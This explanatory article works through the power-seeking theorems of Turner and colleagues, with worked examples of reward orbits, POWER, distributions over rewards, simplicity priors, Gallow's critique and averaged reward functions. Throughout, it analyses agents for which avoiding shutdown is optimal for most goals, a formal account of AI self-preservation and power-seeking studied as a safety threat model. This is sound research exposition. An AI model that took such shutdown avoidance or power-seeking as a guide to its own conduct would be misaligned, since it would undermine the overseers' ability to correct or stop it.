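# Power-seeking theorems applied to distributions and sets of reward functions

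## What do the power-seeking theorems prove for a single reward function?

Power-seeking theorems are about agents that pursue a goal as well as possible. They describe environments in which most goals, in a precise sense of "most", make it best for the agent to keep its options open and, in particular, to avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) gave the first such formal theory for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts to collect reward.

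The theorems build on an older claim, usually called instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell each argued that a highly intelligent agent would tend to seek power almost regardless of its final goal, because resources and continued operation help with nearly any goal. Marvin Minsky illustrated this with a machine that turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, its only task. Sceptics, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, have replied that such stories wrongly attribute human drives to machines. Turner and colleagues avoid that dispute by not assuming any drives. Their agent has only a goal and the best possible plan for it, so any tendency towards power has to come from the structure of the environment.

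The main practical concern is whether people can shut a system down. A common reply is that they could simply turn a misbehaving system off. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, answers that plans which avoid shutdown score higher under the vast majority of objectives. How far the theorems support that answer depends on what they count and what they assume.

Whether an agent tends to seek power also depends on how many goals it has. An agent might maximise the average of several goals, learn the right one late, or have to satisfy a group of people through a vote. Whether the tendency holds in these cases depends on the details of the single-goal case, which is already more complicated than the slogan.

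### States, rewards and a world with three outcomes

The theorems concern a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each moment the world is in one of finitely many states, and the agent's action in that state determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, which the agent receives each time it visits that state. A policy assigns an action to each state.

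The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. The agent considers little beyond the next state when γ is close to 0, and cares about the distant future almost as much as the present when γ is close to 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more expected discounted reward. In the limit where γ reaches 1, rewards that the agent collects only once stop mattering, and the best policy, called average-optimal, is the one with the highest average reward per step over an endless run.

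A very small world is enough to show most of what the theorems do. The agent begins in a start state with two actions. "Shut down" takes it to a state called off, where it remains for good. "Survive" takes it to a state called the hub, and from the hub it moves to outcome x or to outcome y and remains there for good. Suppose the three outcomes carry the rewards 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent maximises average reward. The start state and the hub each come up once, so their rewards are irrelevant. Survival is the best choice exactly when the better of x and y pays more than off. There are six ways to hand out the three rewards:

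| Reward of off | Reward of x | Reward of y | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survive, then x |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survive, then x |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survive, then y |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survive, then y |

Survival is optimal in four of the six cases. This is true for any three different rewards, because two of the six arrangements assign the largest reward to the off outcome and the other four assign it to a surviving outcome.

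### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The six rows of the table form an orbit, which is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting which states get which rewards. The orbit is smaller when some rewards are equal, because swapping equal rewards changes nothing. For example, the orbit of the rewards (10, 10, 0) for off, x and y has only three members. The agent is indifferent in two of them and strictly prefers survival in the third.

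Turner and colleagues actually permute the rewards of all five states, including the start state and the hub. If the five rewards are all different, there are 120 permutations. These fall into 20 groups of six, and the permutations within a group differ only in how three rewards are assigned to off, x and y. Survival is optimal in four of the six permutations in each group, so the proportion is still two-thirds.

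"Most" has a technical meaning based on this count. Suppose two quantities depend on the reward function, such as the value of surviving and the value of shutting down. The first exceeds the second for most reward functions, written ≥most, when in every orbit at least as many members make the first strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. At least half the members of every orbit therefore make the first at least as large as the second. The theorems use the same definition for orbits of distributions over reward functions. A single known reward function is the special case with no uncertainty.

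This is stronger than the everyday word suggests because it covers every orbit, so it still holds for a specially chosen family of reward functions, as long as the family includes the permutations of its own members. It is also weaker, since half of each orbit is enough to satisfy it and every member of an orbit counts equally. The basic theorems guarantee only that half, so the "vast majority" in Turner's reply to the off-switch argument needs further support.

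### Measuring power

The theorems come in two kinds. Some concern which action is optimal. Others concern which action leads to more power, and for those Turner and colleagues need a number. They take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by an average. Choose a state s and a distribution over reward functions. For each reward function R, work out the best the agent could do from s, with a policy tailored to that R, and then average the results. The formula is

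POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where V(s, γ) is the highest discounted reward that any policy can earn from s under R, and E is the average over the reward functions in the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s to begin with, over which the agent has no control. The factor in front converts an endless sum into something like reward per step, which keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1.

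Suppose every state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At off, the agent collects R(off) forever, so V is R(off)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(off) leaves γR(off)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives R(off). The average of R(off) is 1/2, so any dead end has a POWER of 1/2 under these rewards.

At the hub, the agent can pick the better of x and y and keep it, so the same cancellation leaves the larger of R(x) and R(y). Two independent uniform draws both fall below t with probability t², so the larger has density 2t and its average is the integral of 2t² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. A state with two lasting options therefore has POWER 2/3 at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

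A lasting option adds more POWER than one the agent can use only every other step. Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for a state where the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return on the next step. The state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is near 2/3 for an impatient agent (γ near 0) and falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

These values are for one distribution, and another distribution can reverse their order. If the distribution contains only the reward function in the first row of the table, off has POWER 10 and the hub has POWER 5. In the four rows where survival is optimal, the hub has more POWER than off. So the claim that off is less powerful is again about most members of each orbit.

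An action can also lead to a state with more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment with independent uniform rewards in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3. The probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is best, while POWER also depends on how much better it is. This is why the results about POWER and optimal actions have separate proofs.

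### The swap behind the proofs

The proofs all rely on swapping rewards between outcomes, which the table can illustrate. In the row (10, 5, 0), shutting down is strictly best. Swapping the rewards of off and x gives (5, 10, 0), where survival is strictly best. The same swap turns the other shutdown row, (10, 0, 5), into (0, 10, 5), which is also a survival row. Two different rows never become the same row, because repeating the swap restores the original. Each shutdown row therefore has its own partner among the survival rows, so there are at least as many survival rows as shutdown rows.

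Not every survival row has a shutdown partner. The exchange turns the rows (5, 0, 10) and (0, 5, 10), in which y is the best outcome, into each other. These two extra rows raise survival's share above one half.

The general argument needs only a few more symbols. Let φ be a swap of states, meaning a permutation that exchanges some states in pairs and leaves the rest alone, and let φR be the reward function R after the swap. Suppose that the options following action a contain a copy of the options following action a′: the swap φ turns each thing the agent can do after a′ into something it can do after a. Write V(a, R) for the best value available after a. Whatever the agent could earn after a′ under R, it can earn after a under φR, so V(a′, R) ≤ V(a, φR) for every R. Because φ undoes itself, the same inequality applied to φR reads V(a′, φR) ≤ V(a, R). Now suppose that a′ is strictly better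 than a under R. Then

V(a′, φR) ≤ V(a, R) < V(a′, R) ≤ V(a, φR)

and a comparison of the two ends shows that a is strictly better than a′ under φR. Every reward function that favours a′ has a partner in the same orbit that favours a.

A second swap can strengthen the count. In the three-outcome world, exchanging off with y sends the two shutdown rows to the two surplus rows. Each shutdown row is then paired with two survival rows, and no survival row is paired twice, so the survival share is two-thirds. A similar count with three surviving outcomes would give three-quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) establishes that share for shutdown avoidance in a toy environment, as part of a wider theory of decision procedures whose choices shift when their inputs are permuted.

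### Keeping options open at any discount rate

The results of Turner and colleagues require different things to be symmetrical. Proposition 6.9 has the strictest requirement, but it holds for every discount rate.

It compares whole histories using visit distributions. A policy's visit distribution lists how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. With γ = 1/2, shutting down at once gives weight 1 to the start state and weight 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 to off. Surviving and choosing x gives weight 1 to the start state, 1/2 to the hub and 1/2 to x. A policy's value is the sum of each state's weight times its reward.

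Let F(a) be the set of visit distributions of all policies that take action a in state s. Suppose F(a) contains a copy of F(a′), by a single swap that works at every discount rate. Proposition 6.9 then has two parts, each for all γ from 0 to 1:

- expected POWER after a ≥most expected POWER after a′, provided that the agent cannot return to s after taking a′;
- P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal), provided that the only way from s to the states that lie beyond a and a′ is to take one of those two actions, or an equivalent one, in s.

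With a single known reward function, the probability in the second part is 1 or 0. If, in addition, some visit distribution in F(a) outside the copy is uniquely optimal for at least one reward function, the reverse ≥most statement is false for γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the tilt towards a is strict.

The three-outcome world fails the condition. Off is one step from the start and x is two steps away, so no relabelling of states turns the visit distribution for Off into the one for x. When the condition fails, the conclusion can fail too. The example below comes from Turner and colleagues' definitions by direct counting, though they do not give it.

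With γ still at 1/2, the rewards −10, −10, 0, 1 and 1 can be assigned to the five states in 30 distinct ways. Given the weights above, shutting down is better when the reward of off exceeds the average of the hub's reward and the larger of the rewards of x and y.

- In 12 arrangements off gets −10, and survival is better in all of them.
- In 12 arrangements off gets 1. Only one other state also has a 1, so the average on the other side is at most 1/2, and shutting down is better every time.
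- In the remaining 6 arrangements off gets 0. Shutting down is better in 4: the three where the hub has −10, and the one where x and y both do.

The total is 16 to 14 in favour of shutdown. Going through the hub exposes the agent to one more reward that might be very low, and an agent this impatient gives that early reward a lot of weight.

Adding a state called powering down between the start and off restores the symmetry, because both routes then take two steps. Swapping powering down with the hub and off with x turns the single shutdown history into the history that survives and ends at x, so Proposition 6.9 now applies at every discount rate. For example, if the shutdown route has a higher return at γ = 1/2 than the hub followed by the better of x and y, then after the swap the surviving route has at least that higher return, and the shutdown route has a lower one.

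Such exact matches are rare, and Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy. They give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. They write that the proposition "suggests" that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, since breaking it strictly reduces the available options.

### Larger sets of end states, and shutdown

If the agent maximises average reward, the length of the route no longer matters and a much looser symmetry is enough. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 depend on this assumption about the agent.

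What the theorem compares are recurrent state distributions, which record how often the agent visits each state in the very long run. In the three-outcome world there are three of them: all the time at off, all the time at x, or all the time at y. In other environments one might be a loop, with half the time in one state and half in another. Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run patterns, all within reach of state s. Theorem 6.13 has two conditions. D must contain a copy of D′. And any other pattern that could be uniquely best for some reward function must share no states with the patterns in D or D′. Then

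P(some pattern in D is average-optimal) ≥most P(some pattern in D′ is average-optimal).

Without the second condition, a third pattern could use some of the same states. Swapping the rewards would then change that pattern's value too, possibly raising it above the values of both patterns being compared. As in Proposition 6.9, the reverse statement is false if D contains something useful besides the copy.

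In the three-outcome world, D′ contains off, D contains x and y, and the swap exchanges off with x, leaving y unmatched. No pattern lies outside D and D′, and the hub is not involved, so the theorem gives the result in the table. The same reasoning applies to environments with repeated structure. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms. Its long-run patterns divide into three matching groups, one for each room, and the patterns in any two rooms contain a copy of the patterns in the third.

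Corollary 6.14 singles out one state. Suppose that from s the agent can reach at least two different states in which it could remain forever. Pick one of them. Then for most reward functions it is average-optimal to end up somewhere else, or at least no worse:

P(some other long-run pattern is average-optimal) ≥most P(remaining in the chosen state is average-optimal).

If there is a third state in which the agent can stay put, the reverse statement is false. This requires very little of the environment, because any two such states are copies of each other under the permutation that swaps them.

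By itself, the corollary covers only where the agent settles, not which states it passes through. For example, average-optimal robots tend not to stay forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room, but they may well cross it. Shutdown is different because an agent can't leave the off state. To settle anywhere else, it must never enter that state, so avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for most reward functions.

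The best-known illustration is Pac-Man. It keeps the dynamics of the video game but drops the score, so a reward function can assign any number to any configuration of the screen. In the example position, a ghost waits to the left. Moving left kills the player and leads to a "game over" state that never changes, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns reachable. By Corollary 6.14, most reward functions make it average-optimal not to go left, although hardly any of them resemble the real score. The corollary again guarantees only that this share is at least one half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* raises the possibility that as few as one in a million reward functions make immediate death average-optimal.

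These results don't predict an agent's next action, for two reasons. The first is that Theorem 6.13 covers where the agent ends up in the long run, but not how it gets there. It settles the choice of action only when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such situations are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

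The second gap concerns agents that are patient but not perfectly patient, with γ close to but below 1. POWER varies continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so at discount rates close enough to 1. The paper leaves the corresponding extension for optimal actions to future work.

### Limits that the authors state

These results apply to finite, fully observable environments and to agents that follow an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but have not proved it.

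An example from the paper's appendix shows how much the result depends on assuming an optimal agent. In one state, half of the available actions lead to one outcome and half lead to another. A second state leads to three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one specific action out of 10^(10^10). For most reward functions, the second state has at least as much POWER as the first. But an agent that has to discover the actions by trial would almost never find those two, so in practice it can do more from the first state.

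The symmetry conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An environment that lacks them may or may not show the tendency, and the theorems don't determine which. The main obstacle to meeting the conditions is irregular randomness. If the surviving routes reach their end states with uneven probabilities, there may be no swap that produces an exact copy, however similar the two sides look. The paper leaves "almost similar" sets for future work.

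The pairwise comparisons also do not combine into a ranking. In the table, outcome x has a higher reward than off in three of the six rows, and off has a higher reward than y in three of the six, so both comparisons meet the definition of "most". Only one row, (5, 10, 0), satisfies both. Turner and colleagues similarly warn that a dead end may have less POWER than a second state for most distributions, and the second less than a third for most distributions, without the whole ordering holding for most.

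The discount rate γ also matters, as the 16-to-14 count suggested. In the paper's main example, the agent chooses between going left, towards a region with one state where it can settle, and going right, towards a region with two. If rewards are independent and identically distributed and γ is 0, the agent compares only the rewards of the two states immediately ahead. Either reward is equally likely to be larger, so left and right are equally likely to be optimal, and the extra option on the right makes no difference. Proposition 6.9 still holds in this case because ≥most permits equality. Its guarantee of a genuine tilt applies only when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

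The last limit is that giving every member of an orbit the same weight is a convention. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to write down some members than others, since they usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to pick out the members that carry no bad incentive. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the separate question of whether a count of permutations supports any forecast about real systems.

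## What do the theorems say when the reward function is drawn from a distribution?

People who want to predict an agent's behaviour often don't know its exact reward function. Turner and colleagues give the example of a designer who adds rewards to speed up learning or encourage exploration, when outsiders can't see the exact form of those rewards. In other cases, the agent may not exist yet. The best available description of its goal is then a probability distribution over reward functions.

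The uncertainty here belongs to the observer, not the agent. Chance picks a reward function R from a distribution D, the agent learns R in full before it acts, and it then follows an optimal policy for R. (An agent that has to act before it learns R faces a different problem.)

### The probability that an action is optimal

The optimality probability of an action a in state s is the probability that at least one optimal policy for R takes a in s, when R is drawn from D. Turner and colleagues write it P_D(s, a, γ). P_D(a) is enough when the state and discount rate are clear.

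The words "at least one" matter when there are ties. Suppose an agent in the three-outcome world maximises average reward, and separate fair coin flips set the rewards of off, x and y to 1 or 0. Of the eight equally likely results, survival is strictly best in three, shutdown is strictly best in one, and the other four are ties. Survival is therefore optimal with probability 7/8 and shutdown with probability 5/8. These add up to more than 1 because a tie counts for both actions, but ties add the same amount to each, so they don't change which action is more likely to be optimal.

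If the three rewards are instead independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so survival is optimal with probability 2/3.

### Permuting a whole distribution

Applying a permutation φ to a distribution D over reward functions gives the distribution φD. A sample from φD is a reward function drawn from D and then permuted by φ. The orbit of D is the set of all distributions that permutations produce from D in this way.

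For example, suppose D puts 70% probability on the rewards (10, 5, 0) for off, x and y, and 30% on (0, 5, 10). Survival is optimal only under the second reward function, so the probability that it is optimal is 30%. Swapping the rewards of off and x gives 70% on (5, 10, 0) and 30% on (5, 0, 10). Survival is optimal under both of these reward functions, so the probability rises to 100%.

This reversal is an instance of the swap argument for single reward functions. Suppose the options after action a contain a copy of the options after a′, by way of a swap φ, and that no third option interferes. Whenever a′ is optimal under R, a is then optimal under φR, so P_D(a′) ≤ P_φD(a). The same reasoning applied to φD gives P_φD(a′) ≤ P_D(a). If D favours a′, these combine into

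P_φD(a′) ≤ P_D(a) < P_D(a′) ≤ P_φD(a)

and the two ends show that φD favours a. In the example, with shutdown as a′, the four numbers are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. As with single reward functions, each distribution that favours a′ therefore has its own partner that favours a.

The results about optimal actions hold for the orbit of any distribution D, but the results about POWER require bounded rewards so that the averages exist.

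### From ignorance to certainty

How much we can conclude from the theorems about a particular distribution depends on the size of its orbit. Exchangeable distributions are at one extreme because they stay the same when states are permuted, so each one's orbit contains only itself. The standard example is drawing each state's reward independently from the same distribution, but the rewards can also depend on one another, as when each is a shared random level plus independent, identically distributed noise.

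An exchangeable distribution is the only member of its orbit, because every permutation leaves it unchanged. Lemma B.3 in Turner and colleagues' paper uses this fact. A ≥most inequality holds for at least half the members of each orbit, so it must hold for an exchangeable distribution.

The two sides of the inequality can be equal. If every state always has a reward of 1, the distribution is exchangeable and both actions are optimal with probability 1. The inequality is guaranteed only if the environment also has the right symmetry. Choosing at random among the 30 arrangements in the earlier γ = 1/2 example gives an exchangeable distribution, yet shutdown is optimal with probability 16/30.

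The lemma can also refute a claim about "most" distributions with a single calculation. In one small environment with independent uniform rewards, an action leads to more POWER but is less often optimal. Turner and colleagues show that this action leads to more POWER for most distributions. But it can't be more likely to be optimal for most distributions, because the uniform distribution is the only member of its orbit, and the action is less likely to be optimal under it.

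A single known reward function is the other extreme, and most realistic beliefs lie between the two. Suppose an observer is 90% confident that the agent's reward function gives 1 to off and 0 to everything else. The remaining 10% is split equally between the reward function that gives 1 only to x and the one that gives 1 only to y. Shutdown is then optimal with probability 90%. Permuting the three outcomes produces two other distributions, with the 90% on x or on y, and under each of these survival is optimal with probability 95%. Survival is therefore more likely to be optimal under two of the three distributions, as the theorem guarantees, but the observer should still expect this agent to shut down.

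The table varies the probability that only "off" has a reward and splits the remaining probability equally. These figures are calculated directly, not taken from the paper.

| Probability on off | Survival optimal under this distribution | Survival optimal under each other member | Members that favour survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 66.7% | no other members | 1 of 1 |
| 45% | 55% | 72.5% | 3 of 3 |
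| 60% | 40% | 80% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 10% | 95% | 2 of 3 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 2 of 3 |

The first row is exchangeable across the three outcomes, and the last is a single known reward function. Between 60% and 100%, the count stays at two of three, while the chance of survival under the observer's own distribution falls from 40% to zero. Turner and colleagues aptly compare the members of an orbit to voters, since each member counts once regardless of how large its margin is or how well it describes the agent.

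The table permutes only the three outcomes. If the start state and the hub are permuted too, the 90% distribution has 30 distributions in its orbit. Survival is ahead in 18 of these, shutdown is ahead in 8, and they tie in 4.

To make a forecast from a count of members, an observer must also assume how likely each member is. If the observer thinks all the distributions in a row's orbit are equally likely to be the right one, the chance of survival is 2/3 in every row. In the 90% row, for example, it is the average of 10%, 95% and 95%. But that observer is no longer 90% confident in shutdown and now holds an exchangeable belief.

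### Whether every member should count equally

Giving every member of an orbit equal weight is only a convention, even when the members are distributions rather than reward functions. An observer who thinks that designers would never choose a certain reward function can give it a low probability in D. The orbit of D then includes distributions that give the same low probability to a permuted version of that reward function. The theorem counts these distributions equally with D, although any good reason for believing D is also a reason to disregard the rest of its orbit.

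The theorems support part of the reply by Turner and colleagues that designers may still struggle to find the reward functions without bad incentives. Because the theorems hold for every orbit, no list of reward values is safe in itself, and safety has to come from giving the right rewards to the right states. Even if all the rewards are small or nearly equal, survival is at least as good as shutdown in at least half of the ways to assign them to states.

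The theorems do not measure how hard it is to assign rewards well. In the three-outcome world, a designer can easily make shutdown optimal by giving the "off" outcome the highest reward, but the resulting agent shuts down immediately and does no work. Designers usually want an agent that works until someone tells it to stop, and counting permutations does not show how much effort it takes to find a reward function that produces one. Training may also rule out many of the permutations.

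### Simplicity priors

One way to weight the members unequally is to assume that simple goals are more likely. A simplicity prior gives each reward function a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. People have argued online about whether such a prior would void the theorems' results.

The swap provides a partial defence. Suppose that shutdown is strictly best under R, and that the shortest program for R has K bits. A program that computes R and then swaps two sets of states computes φR, under which survival is strictly best. If the swap takes k extra bits, φR has a program of at most K + k bits, so its probability is at least 2^(−k) times that of R. Different reward functions have different partners, so these inequalities can be added up:

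P(survival is strictly best) ≥ 2^(−k) × P(shutdown is strictly best).

The strength of the guarantee depends on k. Defenders of the argument described k as a reasonably small constant. Critics replied that the program has to identify a swap that works and may need to describe the whole environment to do so, which could easily take more than 100 bits. With k = 100, the guaranteed ratio is less than one in 10^30. Even in an easy case, where a world has 1,000 states and exchanging two of them is enough, specifying the pair takes about 19 bits, and the guaranteed ratio is about one in 500,000.

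Adding options improves the equal-weight count but not this bound. Suppose there are 1,024 swaps, so that each shutdown reward function has 1,024 survival partners. Specifying which swap to use takes another 10 bits, which divides each partner's guaranteed probability by 1,024. Together, the partners are guaranteed no more probability than one partner was when there was only one swap.

Defenders also point out that the bound is probably very loose. It counts only the survival reward functions that a program builds by permuting a shutdown one, but many survival reward functions have short programs of their own. For example, "reward only x" needn't be longer than "reward only off". This argument is plausible but unproven, because a programming language could make shutdown goals especially short. Relabelling the states in that language would give another simplicity prior, and at least half of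 the distinct priors obtained this way would favour survival or be indifferent. But an observer who has reason to use the original language is in the same position as the observer with 90% confidence in shutdown. The theorems therefore hold for a simplicity prior's orbit but guarantee very little about the prior itself.

### Random desires in decision theory

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow takes a more direct approach and assigns probabilities to everything an agent might want. Gallow does this to test instrumental convergence, and with it Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. For the sake of argument, Gallow accepts that without careful planning an agent's desires would be like a random sample, though training an agent for a task might well make it more likely to want to do that task.

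Desires assign a number to each possible world, meaning each way that things might turn out. Gallow calls them "sampled randomly" if they satisfy three main conditions:

- the expected value is the same for every world;
- each world's value is as likely to exceed that expected value by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount;
- the values of different worlds are independent.

The values are "sampled normally" if they are also independent draws from one normal distribution. Normal sampling is exchangeable, but random sampling may not be, because it lets some worlds' values vary more widely than others. The 90% distribution satisfies neither definition, since off has an expected reward of 0.9 and x has an expected reward of 0.05.

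Gallow mostly considers what he calls grand-world decisions, in which the description of a world includes the act, so no world could result from two different acts. He notes that Turner and colleagues start from small worlds, where different acts can lead to the same result. The three-outcome world meets the grand-world condition if its three complete plans count as the acts, since each plan leads to a different outcome.

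If desires are sampled randomly, any two acts are equally likely to be preferred. Subtracting the common expected value from every world's value makes each value symmetric around zero. The difference between two acts' expected utilities is then a weighted sum of independent, symmetric values, so it is also symmetric around zero and is positive as often as it is negative. Shutting down is therefore as likely to be better than "survive, then x" as it is to be worse.

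With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best. Under normal sampling, an act is more likely to be best if it leaves less to chance. Gallow measures this by squaring the probability that the act gives to each world, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. An act with a certain result scores 1, and an act that splits its probability evenly between two worlds scores about 0.71. High and low values tend to cancel out when averaged over several worlds, so a risky act usually has a middling expected utility, while an act with a certain result is more likely to be either the best or the worst.

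In Gallow's illustration, the chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%, so the effect is modest. A direct calculation gives the same figures for acts that divide their probability evenly among one, two and four worlds.

Gallow also proves that in a grand-world decision with n acts and randomly sampled desires, each act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. This is because an act beats each rival half the time, and beating one rival makes it more likely to beat the others.

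Together, these results imply that survival is optimal in the three-outcome world with a probability between 50% and 75%, though Gallow does not state these limits. Shutdown is best at least a quarter of the time, and it can't be best more than half the time because it beats "survive, then x" only half the time. The probability that survival is optimal is close to 50% if off's value varies much more widely than the values of x and y, and close to 75% if off's value varies much less. It is 2/3, as in the orbit count, when all three values have the same distribution. Other assumptions besides equal counting can therefore favour survival, but they must still prevent off from having an advantage.

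Decisions with several stages give the closest match to the power-seeking theorems. In a game that Gallow calls Take or Wait?, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. Under normal sampling, every complete plan is equally likely to be best, and only one takes the first prize. With ten prizes, an agent that always ends up with one therefore waits on the first day with probability 90%. The three-outcome world is the same game with three prizes, where off is the first prize.

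Gallow finds a similar bias towards keeping one's current desires. Suppose an agent can either change its desires, after which it will certainly choose a, or keep them and then choose between a and b. The agent is more than 50% likely to keep them. The comparison is again between one outcome and the better of two others, so the probability is exactly 2/3 if the three outcomes' values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

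Gallow finds no general bias towards the other means that Bostrom expects most agents to pursue, such as acquiring resources or improving technology, and concludes that the biases give at most weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. This is partly because Gallow counts an act as favoured if its chance is above 1/n in a choice among n acts, so a favoured act can still be unlikely.

A bias towards having more choices can also work against survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with normally sampled desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing. The bias favours staying on in the off-switch examples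 because shutdown ends all further choice, but in this game the safe option does.

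## Does an agent that optimises the average of many reward functions still tend to seek power?

The agents considered so far know their reward function when they act, even if observers don't. Other agents have to optimise several reward functions at once, perhaps because they have several users or because their designers couldn't settle on one goal. The simplest rule for such an agent is to choose the policy with the highest return (total discounted reward), averaged over the reward functions. This average can be weighted.

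An agent that optimises the average of many reward functions makes the same choices as an agent with that average as its single reward function, so the power-seeking theorems still apply to it. Survival remains the best choice for most versions of the set of reward functions, but the agent often gains less by surviving.

### From many reward functions to one

Let f be a policy's visit distribution, and write f · r for its return under a reward function r, which is the sum of each state's weight times its reward. If the reward functions r₁ to rₙ have weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, then

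w₁(f · r₁) + ... + wₙ(f · rₙ) = f · (w₁r₁ + ... + wₙrₙ)

The left side is the weighted average of the returns, and the right side is the return under a single reward function that gives each state the weighted average of its rewards. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policies maximise both. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bases its whole treatment of uncertain rewards on this linearity.

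For example, take two equally weighted reward functions that assign the states off, x and y rewards of (10, 6, 0) and (0, 6, 10). Their mean is (5, 6, 5). An agent that maximises average reward per step therefore survives and settles in x, although off has the highest reward under one function and y has the highest under the other.

The same reduction works when one reward function is drawn at random and the agent never learns which. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves that maximising expected return under a random reward function is the same as maximising return under the expected reward function. The proof moves the average over reward functions inside the sum over time steps, which is valid when rewards are bounded. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) reaches the same result for a game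 in which a person reveals the true reward function after a delay. As the expected delay grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise the mean reward function.

An agent can earn less when it doesn't know which reward function applies. If a coin flip chose between (10, 6, 0) and (0, 6, 10) and the agent saw the result, it could always earn 10, by choosing off in the first case and y in the second. Without seeing the result, it could earn at most 6 on average.

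### Permuting the whole set

Suppose that one permutation φ relabels the states in every reward function in the set. Averaging first and permuting afterwards gives the same result as permuting first and averaging afterwards:

φ(w₁r₁ + ... + wₙrₙ) = w₁φr₁ + ... + wₙφrₙ

The joint permutations φ therefore take the mean to every member of its orbit. Under the theorem's conditions, survival is at least as good as shutdown for at least half of that orbit. Each member of the orbit comes from the same number of permutations, so survival is also at least as good as shutdown for the means of at least half of the permuted sets. This result is derived from a theorem that Turner and colleagues state for single reward functions and for distributions.

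Permuting the reward functions separately doesn't remove the tendency either. Two copies of (10, 5, 0) have 36 pairs of separate permutations, which divide into six groups of six. Within a group, applying the same permutation to both reward functions turns any pair into any other, so survival is better under the mean in at least as many pairs as shutdown is. Across all 36 pairs, survival is strictly better in 18 and shutdown in 8. The other 10 are ties, which a single copy of (10, 5, 0) never produces.

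### When every reward function favours survival and the average doesn't

Consider two reward functions that assign (0.7, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1) to shutdown, x and y. Survival is strictly best under both, because the first favours x and the second favours y. Their mean is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), so an agent that optimises the average shuts down. It can settle in only one outcome, and x and y each have a lower average reward than shutdown.

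Averaging can make shutdown optimal even when survival is optimal under every individual reward function, but the reverse can't happen. If off is at least as good as x and y under every reward function, the same is true under their mean.

The reason is that the value of the best policy is sublinear, so the best return for a sum of reward functions is never higher than the sum of their best returns. Turner credits this result to unpublished work by Jacob Stavrianos. At a dead end the two are equal, because the agent has no choices. At the hub, an agent that optimises the average loses whatever could have been gained by choosing differently for each reward function.

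The same effect makes this agent behave differently from one that learns its reward function before acting. In the earlier example with a 45% chance that only off has a reward, an agent that learns its reward function survives 55% of the time. An agent that never learns it maximises the mean reward, which is 0.45 for off and 0.275 each for x and y, so it always shuts down. If the 45% moves to x or y, the agent that never learns always survives, so it still survives in two of the three cases.

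Averaging can also change which kind of power is worth having. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) compares two situations. With four possible outcomes, an agent in the first situation can rule out one outcome and then gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second situation, because it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3.

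Now average three such reward functions, each of which gives 1 to a different outcome. The mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Ruling out the worthless fourth outcome has an expected value of 1/3, while raising the probability of one of the others gives only 5/18, or about 0.28. All three reward functions favour the power to promote an outcome, but their average favours the power to prevent one. (Tarsney uses the comparison to show that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The averaging step is a derivation.)

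### How often survival is best and how much it gains

Suppose an agent averages n reward functions whose rewards are all independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The mean rewards of off, x and y are then three independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Survival is therefore best two-thirds of the time for any n, just as it is with a single reward function.

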